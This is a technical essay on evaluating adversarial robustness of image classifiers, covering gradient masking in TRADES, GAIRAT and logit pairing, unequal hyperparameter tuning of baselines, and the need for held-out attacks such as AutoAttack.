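Suppose R and g vary independently and roughly normally, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_g. The highest-scoring of K candidates then beats the average score by an expected m(K) · √(σ_R² + σ_g²), where m(K) is again the expected maximum of K standard normal values. Robustness and gap contribute to this lead in the ratio σ_R² to σ_g². With 20 candidates and σ_R = 1 point, tuning with a perfect attack would select a model 1.87 points more robust than average. If σ_g is also 1 point, the selected model is only 1.32 points more robust than average, and its gap is 1.32 points larger.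 If σ_g is 3 points, the selected model is 0.59 points more robust and its gap is 5.3 points larger.

Masked models are probably rarer than this calculation assumes, with much larger gaps. Suppose one configuration in 100 produces a masked model that outscores all the sound ones. The chance of selecting a masked model is then 18% in a search over 20 configurations, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300, so using more compute to extend the search makes a worse result more likely.

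### How training can mask gradients

**Vanishing gradients.** Croce and Hein explain the failure of cross-entropy attacks with the gradient of the loss at an image x with correct class y:

gradient = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

Here z_i is the network's raw score (logit) for class i, p_i is the probability it gives that class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero. If the correct class's logit is 12 higher than its rival's, the rival's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and PGD works normally. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the lead to 120 and lowers the probability to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for a 32-bit number. Both coefficients then become zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

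Croce and Hein tested this on Atzmon and colleagues' model, for which cross-entropy PGD had badly overstated robustness. Nearly all of the model's gradient entries were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and brought the PGD result much closer to the true robust accuracy.

**Rugged loss surfaces.** A large gradient can also be useless to an attack. If the loss has many small peaks around an image, PGD climbs the nearest one and stops, missing a higher peak within the permitted range that would flip the label.

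Several training methods penalise the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed one such method, ALP, which adds λ times the squared distance between the two sets of logits to the training loss. The network can lower this penalty by keeping its outputs stable across all permitted perturbations. However, the only attacked image in the loss is the one the training attack found, so the network can also lower the penalty by developing a loss surface on which that attack stops at a harmless point.

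Kannan and colleagues judged the pairing weight λ by accuracy under PGD. On MNIST, any value between about 0.2 and 1 worked. On SVHN, most values from 0.5 to 1 helped, and values above 2 gave no benefit. On ImageNet, ALP raised accuracy under targeted attacks from 3.9% to 27.9%. They took the worst result from eight attacks, but none used more than 10 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues soon reduced the accuracy of a public ALP model on ImageNet to 0.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that they used PGD with more steps, and found that the model's loss surface was bumpier than that of ordinary models, with small gradients near the starting point. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) extended the test to more datasets and to logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits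 and takes less compute than ALP. The table gives accuracies under three versions of PGD. Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets.

| Dataset and model | Default PGD (%) | Larger and more steps (%) | With restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, PGD-AT | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
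| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, public ALP model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD-AT | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the masked model had higher accuracy than PGD-AT under default PGD but lower accuracy under the strongest attack. ALP still provided some robustness on CIFAR-10, where an ALP model without adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, more than any model with adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, adding ALP to PGD-AT raised accuracy under that attack by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

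TRADES and most of the distillation losses described earlier also pair outputs, but they compare probabilities, whereas ALP compares logits. In TRADES, the difference between the two outputs reaches its minimum of zero when x′ = x, so the gradient there is also zero. The training attack therefore has to start from an image with a small random shift, and its first direction depends on that shift.

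### Two seeds of one TRADES configuration

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES can produce a model with masked gradients or a sound one from the same settings, depending on the random seed, as in two runs on CIFAR-100.

| Run | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 24.41 | 20.27 | 4.14 |
| Second seed | 28.72 | 10.42 | 18.30 |

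A tuner who ranks by PGD-10 accuracy keeps the second model, which scores 4.3 points higher under PGD-10 but almost 10 points lower under AutoAttack. The standard error of each score on 10,000 images is below half a point, so neither difference is due to chance.

The study counts a run as unstable only if its accuracy under PGD-10 is at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. Square Attack normally leaves accuracy higher than PGD does, so a run whose accuracy is 3 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD-10 is already suspicious, but the study counts it as stable. The number of affected runs may therefore be higher than the study reports.

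At the study's default setting, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three seeds is unstable is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, but even at 35% the chance would be 73%. If the unstable run also has the highest PGD score, as in the pair above, a tuner who keeps the best of three seeds will nearly always keep a masked model. Averaging the three PGD scores would not help much, because the masked runs would raise the average.

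Four things made instability more likely:

- a lower β, the weight of the term that pairs the outputs
- a smaller batch size
- a higher learning rate
- more classes (CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10)

With β = 6 and a batch size of 128, only 1 run in 10 was unstable. That is much safer, but at this rate a search that trains ten models still has a 65% chance of including at least one unstable model.

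A low β also gives higher clean accuracy, so a masked model with a low β can look better than its rivals on both clean and robust accuracy. Without masking, high scores on both would be a good reason to choose it.

Some unstable runs recovered later in training. A tuner who keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy may therefore pick one from the period when gradients were masked, even if the run ended well. Two-stage ranking would reject that checkpoint after running the strong attack on it, but might never run that attack on the sound checkpoints from the same run.

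### Where TRADES stayed stable, and what later work found

TRADES was mostly stable on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 study, which fits its long record there. For example, the robust accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was only about two points lower under the full AutoAttack than under APGD-CE. The problem is therefore a reason to check each TRADES run on a dataset with many classes, but not to distrust every TRADES result.

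Other groups have also had stable runs on CIFAR-100. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained three TRADES models on CIFAR-100 and chose their checkpoints with PGD-10. The models averaged 23.2% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so none can have fallen to near 10%. If each run had a 70% chance of being unstable, the chance of all three being stable would be only 2.7%, so their settings were probably more stable than the 2024 study's default.

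No independent replication of the instability study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The benchmark *PRBench* (2025) includes a TRADES model trained on CIFAR-100 whose accuracy ranges from 32.01% to 27.01% across the standard attacks. PGD-AT has a similar spread, from 28.15% to 24.16%, so the TRADES model shows no sign of masking, but one sound model is little evidence of how often other seeds fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) repeats the instability finding in a literature review but does not rerun the experiment. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that the share of inputs with provable robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. This supports the wider point that seeds can differ greatly, but it does not test whether TRADES masks gradients.

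Researchers still use settings from the affected range. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) trains TRADES on CIFAR-100 with β = 6 and a batch size of 128. In the 2024 study, one in ten runs with these settings was unstable. A model trained this way is probably sound, but the rate is high enough to justify a quick check.

### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

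Masking need not come from a loss that pairs outputs, and more PGD steps do not always expose it. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which trains on attacked images as PGD-AT does but gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. During the training attack it counts κ, the number of steps out of K at which the network still classifies the image correctly. The image's weight is

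w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

With K = 10 and λ = −1, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack step (κ = 0) has a weight of almost 1. At κ = 5 the weight is 0.12, and an image that withstands all ten steps has a weight of about 0.000006. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. Images that the network already classifies robustly therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

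The GAIRAT paper compared several weight functions and values of λ by PGD-20 accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. The function above did best, and lower values of λ gave higher robust accuracy, so tuning on PGD-20 favoured more extreme weights. The same appendix reports that the CW attack cut accuracy to around 40% for both GAIRAT and PGD-AT, which mostly removed GAIRAT's large advantage under PGD-20. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and leaves the problem for future work.

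In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) strengthened PGD against GAIRAT by multiplying the logits by 10 while computing the attack's gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the unchanged network.

| Method | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-20, logits × 10 (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.73 |
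| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 43.89 |

GAIRAT's lead of 7.0 points over PGD-AT becomes a deficit of 2.8. The PGD-20 figures come from the GAIRAT paper and describe models from the last epoch, where PGD-AT suffers from robust overfitting. GAIRAT compares even less well when early stopping is used. Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method, chose the checkpoints with PGD-10, and measured 37.7% for GAIRAT and 48.0% for PGD-AT under AutoAttack. They also found that most methods that, like GAIRAT, give extra weight to difficult images beat PGD-AT under PGD but not under the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

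Two common checks had failed to expose the problem. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, and a version of GAIRAT trained with extra data had scored 59% under AutoAttack, which made the method look robust. But a good AutoAttack score for one configuration does not show that another is robust.

Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling up the logits restores the flow of gradients. This seems surprising, because large logits disabled PGD in the example from Croce and Hein. Kanai and colleagues' measurements suggest an explanation. On most training images, the GAIRAT network gives the correct class only a small lead over the others. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its nearest rival 0.8 and eight other classes 0.3 each. In the gradient formula above, the nearest rival then has only 17% of the total weight on wrong classes, so PGD mostly raises the logits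 of eight classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the nearest rival 95% of the weight, so PGD mostly raises the logit of the class most likely to change the label.

This may also explain the suspicious result from Zhu and colleagues, in which distilling at temperature τ = 0.1 raised PGD-20 accuracy by about four points. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the logits by 10 in the training loss, so the network can fit its targets with raw logits ten times smaller. The probabilities are then nearly flat when an attack uses the ordinary temperature, as with GAIRAT. Nobody seems to have tested this, but repeating the PGD-20 attack with the logits multiplied by 10 would take minutes.

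### Warning signs and how to compute them

A tuner can watch for gradient masking with five measurements. The first three use quantities that the training attack already produces or could produce with little extra computation.

**Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy.** This check records the network's accuracy on training images before and after the training attack. Accuracy should fall, but in the unstable TRADES runs it rose, which means that the attack was on balance making the images easier to classify. This can happen because the TRADES attack does not use the label. It changes the image to move the network's output away from its clean output, and if the clean output is wrong, the new one may be right. PGD-AT's attack uses the label, so a reversal there would be even stranger.

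**First-order stationary condition (FOSC).** This measures how far the attack is from a point where the gradient offers no further improvement. For an attacked image x′ with gradient G, and ignoring the limits on brightness,

FOSC = ε · (sum of the absolute values of G) − (x′ − x) · G

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is zero when every pixel value has moved as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient. Suppose two pixel values have gradients of 0.03 and −0.01, and ε = 8. If their shifts are +8 and −8, FOSC is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. If both shifts are +8, FOSC is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, because the second value has moved in the wrong direction. A high FOSC after the attack's last step suggests that the loss surface is rugged or that the attack needs more steps.

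FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein describe. Its value grows with the size of the gradient, so one threshold may not suit all configurations. Dividing FOSC by 2ε times the sum of absolute gradients removes this dependence and gives a number between 0 and 1 (0.25 in the example). The formula in published code is worth checking, because Talluri uses the name FOSC for the average length of the gradient, which does not measure convergence, and flags models where it is large.

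**Cosine similarity between gradient steps.** For each pair of attack steps, the cosine similarity is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is near 1 if the direction barely changes and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. Low values are typical of a rugged loss surface, but they do not prove masking, because the gradient may also change direction legitimately as an attack nears its maximum. It therefore makes sense to compare each candidate's values with those of a PGD-AT model known to be sound.

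**Sensitivity to logit scale.** This test runs PGD with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If robust accuracy is clearly lower at any other scale than at 1, the ordinary PGD score is too high. Hitaj and colleagues found that PGD-AT was weakest at the ordinary scale and GAIRAT at 10. Four runs of PGD-20 take about half as much computation as Square Attack with 500 queries. An image counts as robust only if it withstands the attack at every scale.

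A model's gradients may be masked if Square Attack, which is query-based, lowers accuracy more than PGD does on the same images. If the two attacks give different results on 20% of 500 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2 points, so it is easy to see when accuracy is 8 points lower under Square Attack. The comparison can miss milder masking, because Square Attack is normally weaker than PGD.

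A query-based attack can also beat PGD because the PGD settings are poor. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. It beat default PGD by 4 to 7 points on their CIFAR-10 models with ordinary adversarial training, and by 13 points on the model with logit squeezing. Judging whether a model masks gradients therefore requires looking at the size of the gap and comparing it with the gap on a sound model under the same attacks.

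None of these signs is conclusive. *Obfuscated Gradients* listed several typical behaviours of masked models, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, and many researchers then treated their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a model can pass the usual five checks and still owe its robustness to masking. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, used a more systematic tool, Indicators of Attack Failure, but it checks only for known faults in the run of a gradient attack. A stronger attack is therefore worth running even on a model that shows no warning signs.

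### Adding noise when FOSC is high

The 2024 TRADES study proposes correcting the instability during training by adding Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC rises above a threshold. The idea came from the unstable runs that recovered on their own, and the noise is meant to cause the same recovery. Adversarial weight perturbation, a popular addition to adversarial training that makes a network tolerate small changes to its weights, did not prevent the instability.

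The repair leaves stable runs alone, but it depends on FOSC to detect the problem and on a threshold that may need its own tuning. Noise also does not always prevent masking. Mosbach and colleagues trained their logit squeezing models with Gaussian noise throughout, and those models still failed under the strongest attack. A run repaired with noise therefore needs to be tested with the same strong attack as any other run before it can be selected.

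The study also suggests changing the settings or retraining with the same ones. At an instability rate of 70%, getting one stable run takes 3.3 attempts on average, and each attempt needs a test that stays reliable when gradients are masked. At the rate seen with β = 6 and a batch size of 128, it takes 1.1 attempts. Unless they need the higher clean accuracy that a low β gives, most tuners will save work by starting from the safer setting rather than repairing or repeating runs from the riskier one.

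## Giving every method the same tuning

A comparison can be unfair even when every model has sound gradients and every score comes from a strong attack on fresh images. Researchers who propose a training method usually try many values of the weight it introduces to find the best one, but they run each older method, or baseline, only with the values from its original paper.

### What extra attempts are worth

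Suppose two methods are equally good, so that configurations picked at random have the same average robust accuracy for both, with a standard deviation of σ. If one method gets n₁ attempts and the other n₂, the first leads by an expected

(m(n₁) − m(n₂)) · σ

where m(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal values. The table gives this lead in points for σ = 1.

| Attempts for the new method | Baseline gets 1 | Baseline gets 5 | Baseline gets 20 |
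|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.34 | 0.64 |

Part of this lead is selection bias, which disappears on new images and new seeds. The rest is a real advantage of the winning configuration, so it remains even under careful testing. But the baseline would have gained just as much from the same number of attempts, so the lead is not evidence that either method is better.

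A published value is better than a random one because someone tuned it for the original experiments. If they kept the best of 20 values, and scores in their setting and the new one have a correlation of r, the published value has an expected advantage of 1.87 · r · σ over a random one. At r = 0.5, a new method that also tries 20 values has an expected lead of 0.93σ over a baseline that uses its published value. How well weights transfer varies a lot. SAAD's clean weight for CIFAR-100 would have lowered the score on CIFAR-10 by almost ten points, while changing RSLAD's weight made little difference above a ratio of 1:1.

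### IGDM's grid search

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, tuned their own method far more than its rivals. They proposed IGDM, the term that SAAD later borrowed. It trains the student's output to change with the image in the same way as the teacher's does. Robust networks are almost linear over small changes, so the difference between outputs at two nearby images is enough to compare their gradients:

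loss = base loss + α · (epoch / total epochs) · D(S(x+δ) − S(x−δ), T(x+δ) − T(x−δ))

δ is the change found by the training attack, and D measures how far apart the two differences are.

Lee and colleagues added this term to PGD-AT, TRADES and five distillation methods. They kept each method's own weights at the published values and chose α by grid search for each combination of base method, dataset, teacher and student. Their appendix lists α for 98 combinations, with values from 0.2 to 220 overall and from 3 to 220 for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100.

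They don't name a validation set or say which attack they used to rank the values of α. They print two sweeps in full, and in both, the chosen α has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the 15 values tried, but not the highest PGD accuracy. Its robust accuracies also match those in the main results. They therefore seem to have ranked the values by AutoAttack accuracy on the test images.

The same two sweeps show how much the size of the search mattered. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. The middle columns are averages over every choice of one or four of the 15 values.

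| Base method | Without IGDM (%) | One value of α (%) | Best of 4 (%) | Best of 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 18.86 | 27.88 | 29.01 | 29.16 |
| ARD | 24.77 | 28.60 | 28.76 | 28.79 |

For ARD, a single random value from the grid would have given 3.8 of the 4.0 points gained, and even the worst value gave 3.1, so the search over these 15 values clearly did not produce the lead. But finding the right range was also a form of tuning. The grid ran from 20 to 300, and RSLAD never needed an α above 10.

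The gains over PGD-AT are less convincing because that baseline is weak. On CIFAR-10, IGDM raised the robust accuracy of a PGD-AT ResNet-18 from 41.12% to 49.63%. The paper on consistency regularization measured 40.43% for the same kind of model at its last checkpoint and 47.63% at its best. Lee and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they used, but their baseline looks like a last-epoch model, and early stopping alone might have produced most of the 8.5-point gain.

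### Could tuning explain the lead over AdaAD?

AdaAD was the strongest competing method. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 student and a BDM-AT teacher, it scored 28.06% under AutoAttack, and adding IGDM raised this to 30.32%. Lee and colleagues also tried several values of AdaAD's own weight λ, which divides the loss between attacked and clean images.

| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
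|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.48 | 25.51 |
| 0.5 | 65.44 | 27.24 |
| 0.75 | 64.98 | 27.42 |
| 1 | 64.43 | 27.82 |

AdaAD's published code already uses λ = 1, so the baseline had the best of these values. (The last AutoAttack figure should presumably be 28.06%. The main results give 27.82% for a variant called AdaIAD, so this is probably a copying error.) They also ran AdaAD properly. When they repeated an experiment from the AdaAD paper, they got 27.81%, higher than the published 26.74%.

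Selecting the best of 15 values could explain about half a point of the 2.26-point lead. At 30% accuracy on 10,000 images, with a correlation of 0.8 between models, the choice of images gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, not counting the variation that all the models share. Combining this in quadrature with 0.2 points for the seed gives 0.29 points, so the best of 15 equally good values would score 0.50 points above their average. The remaining lead of nearly 1.8 points is too large to attribute to luck.

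Lee and colleagues also tuned two other extra loss terms, which gives an idea of how much any tuned extra term can help. They tried 13 weights for a loss that matches the gradients directly and seven for a TRADES-like penalty. The best weights raised ARD's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 and 1.5 points, respectively, while IGDM raised it by 4.0.

IGDM's smallest gains are much less certain. Setting α = 0 recovers the base method, so a search that includes zero can never score below the base method on the images used for ranking. A small gain in every setting is therefore weak evidence. On CIFAR-10 with a third teacher, IGDM raised AdaAD from 50.86% to 51.29%, a gain of 0.43 points that could easily come from luck in the choice of α.

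### When basic settings outweigh the method

Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for every method, which removes one large source of unfairness. Pang and colleagues found that lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduces PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 49.45%, the 7-point loss mentioned earlier. Accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 5.8 points. Clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points, so someone watching only clean accuracy would not notice the drop in robustness.

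These are their AutoAttack accuracies for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight decay | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

TRADES leads PGD-AT by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But the original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with 0.0005. With those mismatched settings, PGD-AT appears 1.25 points ahead, which may be part of why early-stopped PGD-AT seemed to match TRADES.

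Pang and colleagues write that the change raises TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 4 points. In their six direct comparisons, the gain ranges from 2.0 to 3.8 points, so only the largest is close to 4. Two faster forms of adversarial training gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points from the same change, so using one good value for every method does not help them all equally.

A shared setting can also favour the new method. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) proposed ARoW, a version of TRADES whose penalty is larger on images where the attacked network gives the correct class a low probability. They trained every method on CIFAR-10 with and without averaging the network's weights over the later epochs. The closest rival was HAT, another variant of TRADES. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over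 three seeds.

| Method | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.35 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 53.16 | 54.31 |
| HAT | 53.38 | 54.63 |
| MART | 50.95 | 48.94 |
| ARoW | 52.95 | 55.21 |

ARoW beats HAT by 0.58 points with averaging and loses by 0.43 points without it. Both differences are more than three times their standard error. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used averaging for every method, but averaging helps ARoW almost twice as much as HAT and harms MART. Yang and colleagues made an exception for MART's weight decay, using the value from its own paper because MART worked poorly with the common one. MART then scored 51.84%. It would be fairer to include averaging and weight decay in every method's hyperparameter search.

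### Training the rivals for longer

In the original comparison, RSLAD was trained for 300 epochs, ARD and IAD for 200, and the methods without a teacher for 100. Zi and colleagues checked whether this difference mattered by training all the other methods for 300 epochs too. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Original length (%) | 300 epochs (%) |
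|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.83 | 44.73 |
| TRADES | 49.23 | 49.50 |
| IAD | 49.10 | 49.54 |
| ARD | 49.19 | 49.70 |
| RSLAD | – | 51.49 |

Training length accounts for about half a point of RSLAD's 2.3-point lead over ARD, leaving 1.8 points. PGD-AT got worse with the longer schedule, so a fair comparison should use each competing method's better result instead of training them all for longer.

The control equalised only the number of epochs. Zi and colleagues swept RSLAD's loss weight but not the other methods' weights, so sweeping ARD's weight might narrow the gap further, though it probably would not close it.

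### Designing the grid

A weight whose best value could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 220 needs a grid with equal ratios between values. Eight values, each three times the last, cover that range. A second, finer pass around the best value is worthwhile only if the first shows a clear peak. For ARD with a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues settled on α = 10, 8 and 9 for three teachers. A test set of 10,000 images can't reliably separate values that close, so the extra candidates mostly add selection bias.

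A grid can also be too coarse. Pang and colleagues note that Rice and colleagues swept weight decay by factors of ten, starting at 0.0005. That sweep could not show the 3.5-point difference for PGD-AT between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie beyond it. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tried six values of ARoW's weight, from 2.5 to 5, and AutoAttack accuracy rose at every step, from 49.66% to 51.33%. They reported the last value, although 5.5 might have done better. The usual remedy is to extend the grid until the score falls, for the baselines as well. The grid can't be extended past AdaAD's λ = 1, because a higher value would give the clean term a negative weight.

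Tuning one setting at a time works badly when settings interact. Pang and colleagues had to cut the weight decay to a tenth of its usual value for several activation functions (the functions that transform a network's internal signals), because networks using them did much worse at the usual value. A search that tried these functions only at the default weight decay would have rejected them because of that setting rather than the functions themselves. A full grid over several settings avoids this problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Trying five values for each of four settings takes 625 runs.

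Random search draws a new value for every setting in each run. Twenty-five runs test 25 values of each setting, whereas a five-by-five grid tests only five. The chance that at least one of n random configurations is among the best 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 runs and 92% for 50, however many settings the search covers. Bayesian search chooses each new configuration based on the results so far.

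Duesterwald and colleagues compared grid search, random search and a Bayesian method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, on MNIST and SVHN, with 12,000 images held out for tuning. They varied the training attack's limit ε and the share of each batch that it altered. The Bayesian method generally needed the fewest runs to find good configurations, although random search did better with very few runs. Grid search was erratic, since adding a run could move all the grid points. None of the three gained much after about 50 runs, but a search over more than these two settings may need more.

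They also limited how much clean accuracy a configuration could lose. On SVHN, the most robust configuration had 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. With a limit of 14 points, the search found one with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. Applying the same limit to every method prevents a method from ranking first on robustness merely by giving up more clean accuracy.

### What to hold equal

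An equal number of runs is the simplest budget, but it favours methods that take longer to train. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, AdaAD took 10.6 minutes per epoch because its training attack also runs the teacher. IGDM with an attack on the student alone took 3.4 minutes and reached 29.34%, above AdaAD's 28.06%. With equal GPU time, IGDM would get three runs for each AdaAD run. Either budget is defensible if the paper states which it used and how many configurations each method got.

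Methods should have the same search space for every setting they share. For example, if a new method can use separate settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training, the baseline should be able to as well. In experiments by Mendes and colleagues, separate settings cut error under attack by up to 43%. Some methods may still gain more than others from the same tuning. Zimmer and Karame compared single networks, ensembles and distributed training, and found that distributed models benefited most.

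A sensitivity curve shows the result for every value tried, so the reader can see whether a lead depends on one lucky setting. For these methods, the most useful curve plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy as the weight changes. Yang and colleagues drew such curves for ARoW, TRADES and HAT, and ARoW's curve was above the other two throughout under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. This is stronger evidence than their comparison of six ARoW weights with a single TRADES weight. However, the result still depends on weight averaging, which helps ARoW more than it helps the other two methods.

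Every method also needs the same number of fresh seeds once the search has fixed its settings. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.42 points with one seed each, 0.24 with three and 0.19 with five. A half-point lead therefore needs three seeds per method to reach two standard errors. Keeping the best of several seeds for the new method but running the baseline only once would again give the new method more tries.

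### When there is not enough compute

Retuning every baseline is often unrealistic, since a sweep of AdaAD's weight alone can take weeks. Pang and colleagues accept either careful tuning on validation data or a setup that others have long tested. Published settings also have an advantage over hasty retuning, because a method's creators had a strong incentive to tune it well. A competing researcher who searches a poor grid could make the method look worse.

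This argument is strongest when the baseline runs on the dataset and network for which its settings were chosen, and when the new method's lead is large. Even very unequal tuning may not explain all of a 4-point lead over ARD, but it could easily explain a lead of 0.4 points. It makes sense to use the available compute to tune the closest competing method, and to shortlist its settings with training runs that use fewer attack steps.

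Tuning the new method less makes the comparison fairer without extra compute. For ARD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues set IGDM's weight α to 50 with one teacher and 100 with the other two. Judging by their results at 40 and 60, using 50 for all three would have lowered the result with the BDM-AT teacher by about 0.3 points. IGDM would still have led ARD by more than 3.5 points, with each method using a fixed weight.

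## Testing the chosen model with attacks that played no part in the choice

Even when researchers tune the rival methods fairly, each winner's score still comes from the attack they used to choose it. Testing on new images removes the selection bias from that score but leaves the attack gap unchanged. To reveal the gap, researchers have to run a different attack on the chosen model after the search ends.

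A held-out attack can provide an independent check only once. If the tuner drops a model because of a poor result and tests the runner-up with the same attack, that attack has become part of the selection, and the tuner needs another one to check the model finally chosen.

### How a held-out attack must differ

A second attack is informative only if it can succeed where the first one fails. Running PGD-50 on a model chosen with PGD-20 tests very little, because both attacks follow the gradient of the same loss from similar starting points.

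Changing the attack's loss usually makes the largest difference. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained to resist small shifts in pixel values. The most successful version of ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Their improved search (APGD) reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

Neither loss is reliable on its own. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tested both on several older defences, using 100 images for each. Against defensive distillation, which makes the network's outputs extremely confident, accuracy under APGD was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Against a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

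An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, can find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack lowered accuracy further than any of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. One of these models kept 93.56% accuracy under the strongest gradient-based attack and 88.00% under Square Attack. But an attack can differ from the one used for selection and still be too weak to be a useful test. One CIFAR-10 model kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.26% under the full AutoAttack. If a held-out attack leaves accuracy higher than the selection attack did, it does not confirm the model's robust accuracy.

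New starting points help when the loss surface is rugged, as restarts did against the logit squeezing models. Finally, it helps to use an attack designed for the specific defence, which no fixed attack is.

### AutoAttack as a selection attack

AutoAttack is a good held-out test for a model chosen with PGD, but not if it was also used to choose the configuration or the checkpoint, as it was for SAAD's clean weight and apparently for IGDM's α. The published AutoAttack accuracy is then a selection score. Much the same is true after ranking models with targeted APGD-DLR, because that attack alone lowers the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained models nearly as far as the whole of AutoAttack does.

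The harm from choosing a model by its accuracy under AutoAttack depends on how much AutoAttack's overestimate of robust accuracy varies between candidates. If the overestimate varies a fifth as much as true robust accuracy, as it might in a search over learning rates for PGD-AT, the harm is negligible. A search over losses that can mask gradients is much riskier.

AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for ranking candidates when there is enough compute, but the final test then has to use attacks that AutoAttack doesn't include.

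### The 2020 re-evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, it was a held-out test for every existing model, since none could have been tuned against it. They ran it on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers, and measured a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than its published figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine further tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was always lower than published, by more than 10 points in seven tests.

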